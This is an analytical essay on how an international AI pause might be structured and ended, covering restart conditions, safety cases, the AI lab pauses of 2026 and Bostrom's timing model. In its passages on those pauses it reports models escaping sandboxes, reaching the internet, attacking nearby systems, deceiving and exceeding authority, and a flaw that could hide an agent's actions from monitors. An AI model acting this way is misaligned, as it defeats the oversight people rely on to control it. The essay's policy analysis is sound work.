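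China might also see no need for the deal. The critic puts the American lead at about eight months and doubts that it will keep growing or prove decisive, especially as China leads in batteries, electricity and industrial robots. The author answered that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, since whichever country is behind would gain the most from one. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't cover the case where both countries believe they are winning.

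### What openness would expose

If all research were published, someone might use a new method to make an older model dangerous when its weights are already public. Governments also couldn't take the knowledge back if they changed their minds, which is a problem for a plan meant to be reversible. But secrecy has its own risk, because officials can't judge a danger that only a few insiders know about.

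Openness may also slow research less than the authors hope. A company can profit from being first even if others copy it soon, and researchers may prefer an employer who lets them publish. One commenter reports that Romeo Dean has conceded something close to this, and said on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulators. This matters for the comparison with a shutdown because Arnold hoped to avoid having regulators judge individual research methods.

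Privacy is a separate concern because inspectors would be able to read what passes through the data centres, and by the 2030s people would use AI for business, politics and much else. The scenario allows some computing in which nobody keeps users' requests, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* says that fully private use is capped at the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide, while unprotected use may grow to the equivalent of 100 billion. It also finds nothing to stop a government from dropping the protections.

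Alexander answers the broader charge in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* by comparing the rules on chips to American rules on addictive medicines, which require paperwork from factories without turning the country into a police state. The comparison works for the sale of chips, but it doesn't address the critic's worry about the contents of people's conversations with AI.

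In the comments, the author replied that Plan A would still work fairly well with far more private computing, and that surveillance could be worse without a deal, where fewer companies and countries would control frontier AI. The author added that only Plan S could seriously claim to be less frightening in this respect. Another commenter thought that any group powerful enough to carry out Plan A could instead carry out a version that kept more power for itself. A shutdown would give officials less to spy on, although MIRI's version would still have them track researchers and search for small clusters.

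### Restricting compute instead of algorithms

Some people would keep the deal but reverse its priorities, restricting the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve. A proponent calls this variant "Plan A*". Someone who is apparently one of the scenario's authors ranked it among about five plans that could compete with their own.

The reason given for Plan A's choice is that progress from more chips is easier to reverse, since governments can destroy a data centre but can't make researchers forget an algorithm. This is an advantage only if governments would destroy the chips. If Davidson is right that they wouldn't, Plan A leaves a large stock of hardware that can make any later race faster, and restricting compute looks safer. A commenter on Forethought's critique also thought compute was easier to govern than research.

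The variant is more exposed to the discovery of an algorithm that needs very little compute. In a LessWrong discussion of Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a commenter defended Plan A against a similar worry. The commenter argued that sudden improvements that work on far less compute than the frontier uses seem to be rare, and saw no reason why Plan A would make them more common. Their rarity also gives some support to restricting compute, but a plan that deliberately left algorithms free might encourage researchers to look for them.

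## Who decides when development restarts, and by what test

Supporters of Plan A and of a full shutdown both leave future officials to decide when more powerful AI is safe to build. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, examines how governments might make that decision. He imagines an agreement in which China and the members of NATO cap the compute anyone may use for a training run, while a few countries outside it have some ability to develop frontier AI. Countries in the agreement can't switch off one another's chips, so a country that broke the rules would mainly damage its reputation.

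The simplest way to loosen this agreement is to raise the cap. Finke calls a requirement that triggers an increase a "relaxation condition". A "termination condition" ends the agreement altogether, which has the same effect as raising the cap until it no longer restrains anyone. Finke expects a series of gradual increases. Researchers could check for problems after each one, although they couldn't take back a dangerous model that someone had already copied.

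A fixed cap also allows more capable AI as algorithms improve, and Finke accepts that this would happen under his. To stop AI from advancing, governments would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research, as MIRI proposes.

### What makes a good condition

Finke judges conditions by four criteria:

- **Accuracy.** Countries can meet the condition only when development has become safe enough, even if companies try to meet it early or someone tries to keep the halt going forever.
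- **Verifiability.** Everyone can tell whether the condition holds and trusts the evidence.
- **Sovereignty.** Each country keeps enough control over its own affairs, including a plausible way out.
- **Precedent.** Similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

Restart tests that measure the danger accurately tend to be hard to verify. Anyone can check that five years have passed, but a time limit doesn't measure the danger at all. Whether researchers can align superintelligence matters much more and is much harder to establish. Governments may also disagree about which danger must be resolved before development restarts. A government that joined the pause because of extinction risk would probably want to restart at a different time from one that joined because of unemployment.

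Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect it to bring large economic gains. Their fear makes them more willing to accept intrusive rules, while the expected gains make an unnecessarily long halt expensive.

He then rates seven kinds of condition:

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
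|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No recent AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| One joint project for the whole world | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Terms left to a later decision | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

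An agreement with no condition for restarting development suits people who think certain kinds of AI should never exist. It could still end, because general treaty law allows the parties to dissolve any treaty if they all consent. A single country usually can't leave such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow it. Finke rates the precedent for this option as low in his text but medium in his table.

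A fixed time limit is easy to agree on, but companies that expect the pause to end would spend its last months preparing to resume development quickly. They and other interested groups would also know exactly when to lobby.

Counting AI incidents has other problems. One public database recorded 370 in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to people acting maliciously. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause incidents on purpose. A year with few incidents from today's models is also poor evidence about stronger ones. Finke seems to rate the test's verifiability too highly, since he says it may be unclear whether to blame an AI system or the person using it.

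A global project would replace the race between companies, so its managers could spend more on safety without worrying about being overtaken. But they would still have to decide when each further step was safe.

Finke uses "preparedness" to mean alignment research together with society's ability to cope with cyberattacks, unemployment and other effects of AI. It is the only condition he rates high for accuracy. Governments that agreed on every rating could still choose different conditions, depending on how much weight they gave each criterion. Finke doesn't calculate scores, but suppose low, medium and high ratings are worth 1, 2 and 3 points. If all four criteria count equally, a fixed time limit scores highest. If accuracy counts four times as much as precedent, sovereignty three times and verifiability twice, preparedness scores highest.

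### Five years to find a test

Nobody yet knows how to measure preparedness well enough to write it into a treaty, so Finke recommends combining several of the conditions. The halt would last five years, during which the parties would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties couldn't agree on the proposals after five years, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. A country could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it.

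Existing treaties offer little help in deciding when AI development should restart, since none of those Finke surveyed includes criteria for its own success. This is understandable for a ban on biological weapons, which nobody hopes to lift. Governments planning an AI pause would need to define when it should end, which the drafters of these treaties never had to do.

Withdrawal clauses have many more precedents. A country can leave the Biological Weapons Convention on three months' notice. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires twelve months, and a country can't leave while it is involved in an armed conflict. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years. Finke's four-month notice period is shorter than most, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study he cites. He would leave the clause out if no outsider had a realistic chance of competing, because countries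 have used these clauses in controversial ways. For example, many governments still don't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Other proposals do name conditions for restarting. MIRI's draft agreement suggests three: an "established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI, and a globally monitored development project that proceeds carefully. The Statement on Superintelligence names two, broad scientific consensus and strong public support. These reasonable-sounding conditions all become hard to apply when people disagree or stand to gain by manipulating the result.

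### When experts stay divided

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more, assuming AI comes to outperform people at every task.

Suppose a council of ten experts may approve a restart if it puts the risk of catastrophe below 10%. Seven members estimate the risk at 5% and three at 90%. Development restarts if the council goes by the median estimate, which is 5%, but not if it goes by the average, which is 30.5%. The decision would also depend on who sits on the council, so governments would fight over the appointments.

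MIRI's draft and the Statement both require consensus, but neither specifies how many dissenters would prevent one. If the disagreement continued, the halt presumably would too. The public might not support restarting development either, since most Americans in the poll released with the Statement wanted to wait until scientists agreed.

Finke expects experts' views to converge as the risks become clearer. He suggests surveying AI experts in the United States and China now, though he admits their answers would probably conflict. But views may converge more slowly during a halt, because the experiments that would change people's minds might need stronger models.

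Another option is to give experts narrower questions. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems whose solutions most mathematicians would recognise. Finke imagines a similar list for AI safety. One problem might be to build a useful AI system and prove mathematically that it meets its safety requirements. Another might be to explain a powerful model's outputs completely, in terms that people can understand. Experts might agree on whether someone had solved a problem, but they would still argue about whether the list was long enough. Finke doesn't think any of his examples would be enough on its own, and many developers regard proofs of safety as out of reach.

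### When developers learn to pass the test

A restart would be worth billions of dollars to AI companies, so they would work hard to pass any required test. Suppose 30% of the systems they submit are safe, and the test passes 95% of the safe ones and 10% of the dangerous ones. A system that passes on its first attempt has an 80% chance of being safe. But if companies can adjust a rejected system and try up to ten times, with the same odds each time, 65% of the dangerous systems will eventually pass, and a system that passes will have only a 40% chance of being safe.

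Examiners could limit the number of attempts, keep some tests secret and count earlier failures, but they would still have to worry about problems their tests don't cover. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers. None of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to everyone, several people did so within five days. The defence would have met a restart condition based on the first trial, even though it failed in the second.

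Another problem is that one model's success is weak evidence about its successor. This is serious for any condition that raises the cap for all later models. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding computers instead of solving its task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried, which looks like a real improvement. But *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, reports that the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was more deceptive and more inclined to exceed its authority. OpenAI cancelled its release.

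MIRI's requirement of a consensus that alignment methods work is harder to game than a single test because experts can take suspicious results into account. It is also harder to verify because it depends on their judgment. Public support may be easier to manufacture, since companies could advertise and governments could influence their own press.

### When a country gains from blocking a restart

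A country that had fallen behind might want the halt to continue while it caught up in chips or electricity. Under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely by refusing to change them. The condition requiring a joint project would give them another way to do this. Finke points out that any country whose participation is essential can keep the agreement in force by staying out of the project. The Statement doesn't say whose public has to approve. If every country's public had to, a government that controlled its media could prevent a restart without appearing to.

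Finke's plan has the opposite weakness. It apparently lets the halt expire after five years unless the parties agree on something else, so a country that wanted to restart could reject every proposal and wait. Agreement would also be difficult to reach among 33 governments (NATO's 32 members and China). If each independently had a 98% chance of accepting the proposed conditions, there would be only a 51% chance that all of them accepted. Agreement is more likely than that because NATO governments don't decide independently. Finke also suggests that a smaller group of parties could decide for everyone, which would make agreement easier, but the countries left out would have less reason to join.

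The default in a deadlock may therefore matter more than the conditions for restarting. People who think AI is very dangerous will want the halt to continue, while those who fear a permanent ban will want it to lapse. A country that loses the argument under MIRI's default could still withdraw, but its reasons might not count as extraordinary events under a clause like Finke's.

### Leaving the terms to a later body

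Finke takes his two-stage plan from the treaties that protect the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments that weren't yet sure which chemicals to restrict promised to do research and left the limits to later agreements. Two years later, they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. AI advances much faster than the ozone layer was thinning, so Finke would have governments agree on restrictions first and on the terms for loosening them later.

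There is a good case for waiting to set the test for restarting development. Researchers would have five more years of results and could see how the halt affected safety research. Governments could stop development without first settling a scientific dispute that nobody can resolve today. The new organisation could also revise its proposals, whereas a ratified treaty is hard to amend.

The main objection is that this postpones the dispute without settling it. The same governments would have to approve the conditions later, when they would know which of them stood to gain. New evidence can help if they disagree about facts, such as how often a safety method fails. It won't help much if they agree that the risk is 5% but disagree about whether that is acceptable. The ozone negotiators also had an easier task. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica two months after the Vienna Convention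 was signed, which gave governments a visible reason to add restrictions. To lift a halt to AI, governments would need convincing evidence that something terrible was not going to happen.

The objection is strongest against postponing every decision. Governments could leave the technical standards until later but settle at the start who appoints the organisation, how it votes and what happens in a deadlock. They may find it easier to agree on fair procedures while they are unsure who will be ahead in five years. Critics of Plan A made the related complaint that it lacks a way to settle disputes.

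### Safety cases

A safety case could replace a fixed test. The developer would argue that its plan is safe, and reviewers would look for weak points in the argument. A case for a training run might claim that the model can't do serious damage outside the data centre because it has no internet access, monitors will notice any attempt to escape, and staff can shut it down in time. Each claim needs its own evidence. Reviewers can ask for different evidence when a new kind of model appears, which makes a safety case more adaptable than a list of tests.

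Safety cases also suit a system in which officials approve one project at a time, because each case covers only the developer who made it. Raising a compute cap lets every developer, including careless ones, train with more compute.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by receiving rewards for success, should require structured safety documentation to continue. The company calls full safety cases "aspirational" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover what happens when people start using the model. The guidelines recommend tracking whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and stopping the run if this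 reaches a set level.

At the end of November, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI proposed something closer to a condition for relaxing restrictions. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to pass a set capability threshold. InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) says the test for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. The thresholds would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text.

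Perplexity does poorly on Finke's criteria. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published figures because they come from the company's internal code. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the thresholds.

### How the company pauses of 2026 ended

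Three interruptions at AI companies in 2026 show how developers have decided when to restart so far.

After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Engineers then reviewed each kind of work separately. The company also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that staff used the time to secure the research systems, attack them to find weaknesses and extend the monitoring. OpenAI held its largest planned run until smaller ones had provided "more evidence of alignment", but didn't say how much would be enough. It restarted that run on 28 August, once its new requirements were in place, and on 1 September it was still holding back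 some smaller experiments.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. OpenAI set the requirements and decided when it had met them. The government had little part in OpenAI's related decision that August to slow the development of Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. According to Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

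The September pause had clearer conditions for restarting. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI admitted that its safety case had relied on the model being unable to access the live internet. The case also relied on monitors catching any successful attempt, and they did raise an alarm within 15 minutes, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. OpenAI ended the run permanently. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked the system again to look for other gaps, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

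In those further attacks, OpenAI's own agents found unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. If the company had repaired only the original gap, it would have restarted with these routes still open. It fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from the day of the incident. OpenAI announced the wider pause only on 25 September, so that part may have lasted about a week.

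The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had described flaws they found in a separate review earlier that year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

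OpenAI has since made its procedure more formal. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but nobody outside the organisation has to agree to them.

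Less is public about Anthropic's pause. 北京商报 reports that the company froze some of its reinforcement learning environments, stopped non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work after its models broke out of test environments run by outside partners. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks. In November it announced a six-week delay, a separate decision that InfoCom reports was unrelated to any safety incident.

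These pauses are weak evidence about how a treaty would end. A company that halts its own training can resume whenever its managers choose, but under a treaty, rival governments would have to accept the same evidence. The companies also stopped for weeks, kept selling their products, and mostly had a specific fault to repair. Engineers can confirm that a gap in a network is closed, but nobody has a comparable way to check that a superintelligent system would be safe. Waiting also lost the companies money and time every week, which gave them a strong incentive to approve their own repairs.

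The pauses help show what a treaty would have to add. Other countries would need to see the evidence before training resumed, and inspectors would need to check the repairs themselves. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. It could compare safety cases across companies, which no single company can do, but its founders would be the companies that want to restart.

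## The costs of waiting and the risk of a permanent ban

OpenAI ended its pauses within weeks, and had a reason to do so because every week of waiting cost it money. Officials in charge of an international halt might instead have a reason to prolong it, because the public would blame them for a disaster after a restart but would hardly notice a cure that went undiscovered during the halt. A halt that survived cheating and political disputes could therefore continue long after it had stopped being useful.

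### Why a pause might never end

Matthew Barnett made the fullest version of this argument in 2023. He put the chance at 10–50% that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. He thought even a pause that its backers meant to be short could turn out this way:

1. During a pause, overhang builds up, so the jump in capability at a restart gets larger each year.
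2. Nobody can prove that a new system is safe, since it might hide its intentions.
3. Officials who expect a large jump and have no proof of safety will extend the pause, then face the same choice later with a larger overhang.
4. People who want to protect jobs, or who simply dislike change, will support each extension.

Therefore, a temporary pause will tend to become indefinite.

Premise 1 is true as long as chips or better algorithms accumulate. A freeze on chip production would make the jump grow more slowly.

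Premise 2 is true of strict proof, but regulators approve aircraft and medicines without such proof. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research resumed most of it because they judged their precautions good enough. The premise is a bigger problem for agreements that demand near certainty, as MIRI's "established consensus" might.

Premise 3 describes only one of the pressures on governments. A larger overhang also increases the reward for restarting first, so companies and rival countries would push harder to resume as the pause went on. Barnett recognises this, and thinks a pause would probably need something like a world government to last more than a few decades.

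In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the people who would set the date to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. He expects competition to stop them from delaying forever, unless a dominant country or an international body controls the timing. The argument about endless delay therefore applies best to a halt with strong enforcement. MIRI's draft agreement could create one, since either the United States or China could block a restart.

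Barnett cites Germany as evidence that short pauses can become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear power industry for three months. The government then decided to close every plant, and the last ones shut in 2023. But Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, so the accident revived an old plan. The case supports premise 4 more than premise 3, because many Germans had never wanted the plants to reopen.

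Gradual relaxation is the best reply to premise 3. Raising the ceiling fourfold at a time would spread the 1,700-fold jump in the earlier example of a three-year halt over five or six steps, so officials would never have to approve it all at once.

An agreed end date also helps because, if the halt lapses unless governments renew it, those who want an extension have to win the argument each time. But the German suspension also had an end date, and a halt that lapses releases all the overhang at once. An agreement that set an end date and lifted the halt gradually would be harder to extend forever and safer to end.

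### What Bostrom calculates

Most objections to a long halt are about what could go wrong, but Bostrom also asks what people would lose by waiting even if everything went according to plan. He counts only the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a "person-affecting" approach. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise be fatal.

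In his simplest model, people must either launch superintelligence immediately or never do so. Without it, the average person has 40 years left to live. If it succeeds, everyone permanently has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Let *x* be the chance of failure. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

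which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure has little bearing on most proposals for a halt, because their supporters want to build superintelligence later, when it is safer. Bostrom's next model covers that choice. In it, safety research during the wait reduces the risk, but some people die before the launch.

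Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. After a year it is 18%, so the chance of success has risen from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%. In the model, about 2.5% of people die each year, which nearly offsets the gain, so the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of 10%, and the best delay is 9.4 years.

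In general, people in this model should launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, they should launch once it reaches about 19%. If it falls by 50% a year, they should wait until it is 3.4%. If it falls by only 1% a year, they should accept a risk of 69%, because waiting gains so little.

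Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. He discounts the future by 3% a year, so centuries of extra life count for less and avoiding an early death matters more. He also supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, which means people lose more by waiting. Finally, he adds diminishing returns, meaning that people value their next few decades more than decades they might have in a thousand years. For example, few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

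The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how much these changes matter:

| Assumptions, each added to those above | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | No delay |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life twice as good afterward | No delay | 6.7 years | No delay |
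| Diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The pace of safety research will probably vary. Bostrom expects it to speed up once developers have a system capable of AGI, because researchers can then test that system and get help from it. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year, then much more slowly. The best pause often lasts 1.3 years, the combined length of the two fast periods. Bostrom's motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means that if developers could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, they should often hurry toward it and pause there.

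This result depends on a burst of progress that he assumes without measurements. It also depends on people being able to stop at that point and study the system safely. Supporters of a full shutdown doubt both assumptions.

In another version of the model, which includes safety tests, the best plan is a rule for deciding when to launch rather than a fixed date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. Bostrom's own model therefore gives some support to halts that end when the evidence is good enough.

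### Objections to counting only the living

In the discussion of Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to be happy, they don't want the world to end, and they want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but replied that concern for children favours a longer wait and concern for elderly parents a shorter one. The paper leaves out the wish for humanity to survive, which Bostrom deferred to a separate analysis that he has not written.

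Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the choice of ethical view determined the answer. If only people now alive matter, and only AI can make them almost immortal, he argued, then they should obviously gamble on AI. But by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's future on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that philosophers often work out what a single view implies. He also thought governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all future people equally.

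Both are partly right. Governments do plan for people not yet born, for instance when they bury nuclear waste, but they spend far more on the living. Even a government that cared only a little about future generations would reach a very different answer from Bostrom's. One reader repeated his calculation, assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the delay grows from eight months to 11 years. The longer delay cuts the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%, and people can still expect to live about 1,000 years.

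The model's death rate is also too high for a short wait. With about 8.2 billion people alive, 170,000 deaths a day is a yearly death rate of roughly 0.76%, less than a third of the model's 2.5%. Bostrom gets the higher rate by spreading everyone's deaths evenly over time, although most people alive today are fairly young. At 0.76%, his formula gives a delay of about 11 years instead of eight months, even for people who care only about themselves. The true delay would be somewhat shorter because people would age during the wait.

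Another reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely ordinary medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. He does examine that possibility, and in one scenario with an 80% risk, the best pause grows from 6.3 to 18 years if medicine lowers death rates to the level he expects from superintelligence. He told his critics that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but that it has been slow so far.

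Others thought Bostrom had left out outcomes worse than death. If a few people controlled an obedient superintelligence, they could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's model doesn't include this outcome. Adding it would favour a longer wait if the extra time made servitude less likely. But a halt might not reduce that risk, since researchers could learn to make AI obedient without anyone deciding whom it should obey.

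### Delays of months, decades or longer

People who give future generations full weight face a different trade-off. For them, the deaths of individuals during the wait matter much less than the chance that civilisation itself ends. Suppose other dangers, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, have a yearly chance *b* of permanently ending civilisation. If the risk from AI starts at *p* and falls at rate *r*, the chance of reaching a good future after a delay of *t* years is

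*e*^(−*bt*) × (1 − *p* × *e*^(−*rt*)).

It is highest if people launch once the risk from AI has fallen to *b* / (*b* + *r*). The table applies each view to the same technical facts, a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year:

| What people care about | Best delay |
|---|---|
| People now alive, with Bostrom's death rate | 8 months |
| People now alive, with today's death rate | about 11 years |
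| Future generations, with a 1% yearly risk from other dangers | 8 years |
| Future generations, with a 0.1% yearly risk | 29 years |
| Future generations, with a 0.01% yearly risk | 51 years |

The long delays depend on the assumptions that safety research will keep cutting the risk at the same rate for decades, which is optimistic, and that the halt will hold. If there is a 2% yearly chance that the halt collapses and causes a disaster, on top of the 0.1% risk from other dangers, the best delay falls from 29 years to less than two. Someone who cares a great deal about future generations might therefore want a shorter halt than someone who cares only about the living but expects the halt to be stable.

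In 2003 Bostrom calculated that, if all possible future people count equally, a delay of more than ten million years could be worthwhile to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. Barnett replied that a civilisation would change a great deal in that time. If human values are fragile enough to justify so much care over AI, they might also be lost during the wait.

Waiting is worse for some people than for others. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor generally have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain. An ethical view that gives priority to the worst off therefore tends to favour a shorter delay. But those people may not want to take the risk, and his argument doesn't show that anyone else is entitled to take it for them.

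### The case for no restart

Some campaigners want a halt to be permanent. Stop AI, a protest group that uses nonviolent civil disobedience, wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI for good. Its supporters' answer to "then what?" is that human life continues without superintelligence.

The group's main argument is that nobody should build superintelligence because no experiment could show that it will stay safe forever. The premise is true, but the conclusion follows only if no level of risk is acceptable. No experiment can show that humanity will stay safe without superintelligence either, so supporters of the ban have to compare the two risks.

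The group also believes that "human thought should always remain at the forefront of intelligence". Someone who holds this view could oppose even a perfectly safe superintelligence, because they think people would lose their purpose if machines did everything better. Bostrom's numbers wouldn't change their mind, since they don't think a life of 1,400 years would make up for that loss.

Stop AI's proposal would make a restart almost impossible. The group wants a new US agency to enforce the ban, staffed by people who believe that nobody can ever solve the problem of controlling superintelligence, so new evidence could hardly lead to a restart. The group would also destroy existing models at or above the level of GPT-4, forbid AI-generated text and images, and eventually limit the training of neural networks to 10¹² FLOP. A single H100 chip can do that much computing in about a thousandth of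 a second. The group compares the limit to the speed of a computer from 2011, so it may have confused the total amount of computing with its speed. Taken literally, the limit would also end most medical uses of AI, and people would lose many benefits that have nothing to do with superintelligence.

H.F., who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, made a gentler version of the case in January 2024, asking why people should not accept the human condition, in which they grow up, age and die within about a century, and keep it that way for 10,000 years or more. After discussing the idea with others, H.F. no longer thought that stopping technological progress permanently was realistic, and had begun to doubt even a long pause. These doubts were about whether people could do it and did not change H.F.'s view of whether it would be good.

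MIRI's researchers would support many of the same restrictions for decades. But they would regard a permanent ban as a tragedy, even though it would prevent disaster, because people now alive and later generations would miss out on everything a safe superintelligence could do for them. H.F. noted that even Yudkowsky would not say that nobody should ever build AGI.

How much this possibility should worry people depends on how bad they think a permanent ban would be. Take the earlier example in which the chance of a good outcome is 60% if development continues and 85% if a halt holds and ends well. Suppose the halt has a probability *k* of becoming permanent, and a permanent ban is worth a fraction *v* of a good outcome. Ignoring collapse, the halt is better if

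85% × (1 − *k*) + *v* × *k* > 60%.

If a permanent ban is worthless, the halt is better only if *k* is below about 29%. If a ban is half as good as a good outcome, *k* can be as high as 71%. If a ban is at least 60% as good, the halt is better even if it is certain to become permanent. Members of Stop AI would put *v* close to 100%. Barnett's estimate of 10–50% can't be used as *k*, because it includes restrictions that eventually end, and he considers a truly permanent pause unlikely.

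Bostrom thinks a moratorium designed by technical officials is less likely to become permanent than one that comes from a mass movement against AI. MIRI may need such a movement to get a halt, so it has a particular reason to settle in advance how development would restart.

### Could the controls become permanent?

Barnett's most serious worry is that enforcing a long halt would require a global police state. He expects the compute needed for human-level AI to fall eventually to about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also MIRI's proposed training ceiling. That much compute cost around $1 million in 2023, and the price of computing has halved every two or three years. Even if an international ban made chips about ten times as expensive, further progress could cancel the increase within about a decade. Inspectors would eventually have to search people's homes and stop researchers from sharing ideas.

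This is a good argument against a halt lasting generations, but a weaker one against a halt of ten years. For the first several years, inspectors could probably concentrate on data centres and chip factories. The research limits in MIRI's draft would also slow the trend Barnett describes, although they are among the draft's more intrusive parts.

One critic thought people and governments would abandon a pause before accepting surveillance on that scale. Barnett answered that about a quarter of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies, where governments need less consent. His figure shows that harsh controls can last within a country, but it doesn't show that rival countries would impose them on one another. If the critic is right, a very long halt is more likely to collapse than to produce a world dictatorship.

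A halt could also do political damage that outlasts it. Barnett points out that people in eastern Germany still vote differently from those in the west, decades after communist rule. This is evidence that political attitudes can persist, but the East German secret police disappeared within months of the regime's fall. Surveillance powers might last longer after an AI halt, since the governments that held them would still be in office.

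The risks of a halt depend on whom it covers and how tightly it is enforced. According to Bostrom, a national moratorium that exempted the armed forces could move AI development into secret military projects and make it easier for someone to seize power. An international ban that also covered the military might avoid this. However, a tightly enforced ban would leave nowhere for development to continue, so it would be more likely to become permanent, and the body that enforced it might become oppressive.

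Barnett would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but did not think the evidence in 2023 came close to showing that. Someone who puts the risk at 50% might accept far more surveillance than someone who puts it at 5%. Governments could reduce the danger of a police state by limiting inspectors to chip factories and large computing sites, and by requiring a new treaty before anyone searched private homes. They would then have to be willing to end the halt once small computers could train dangerous systems.
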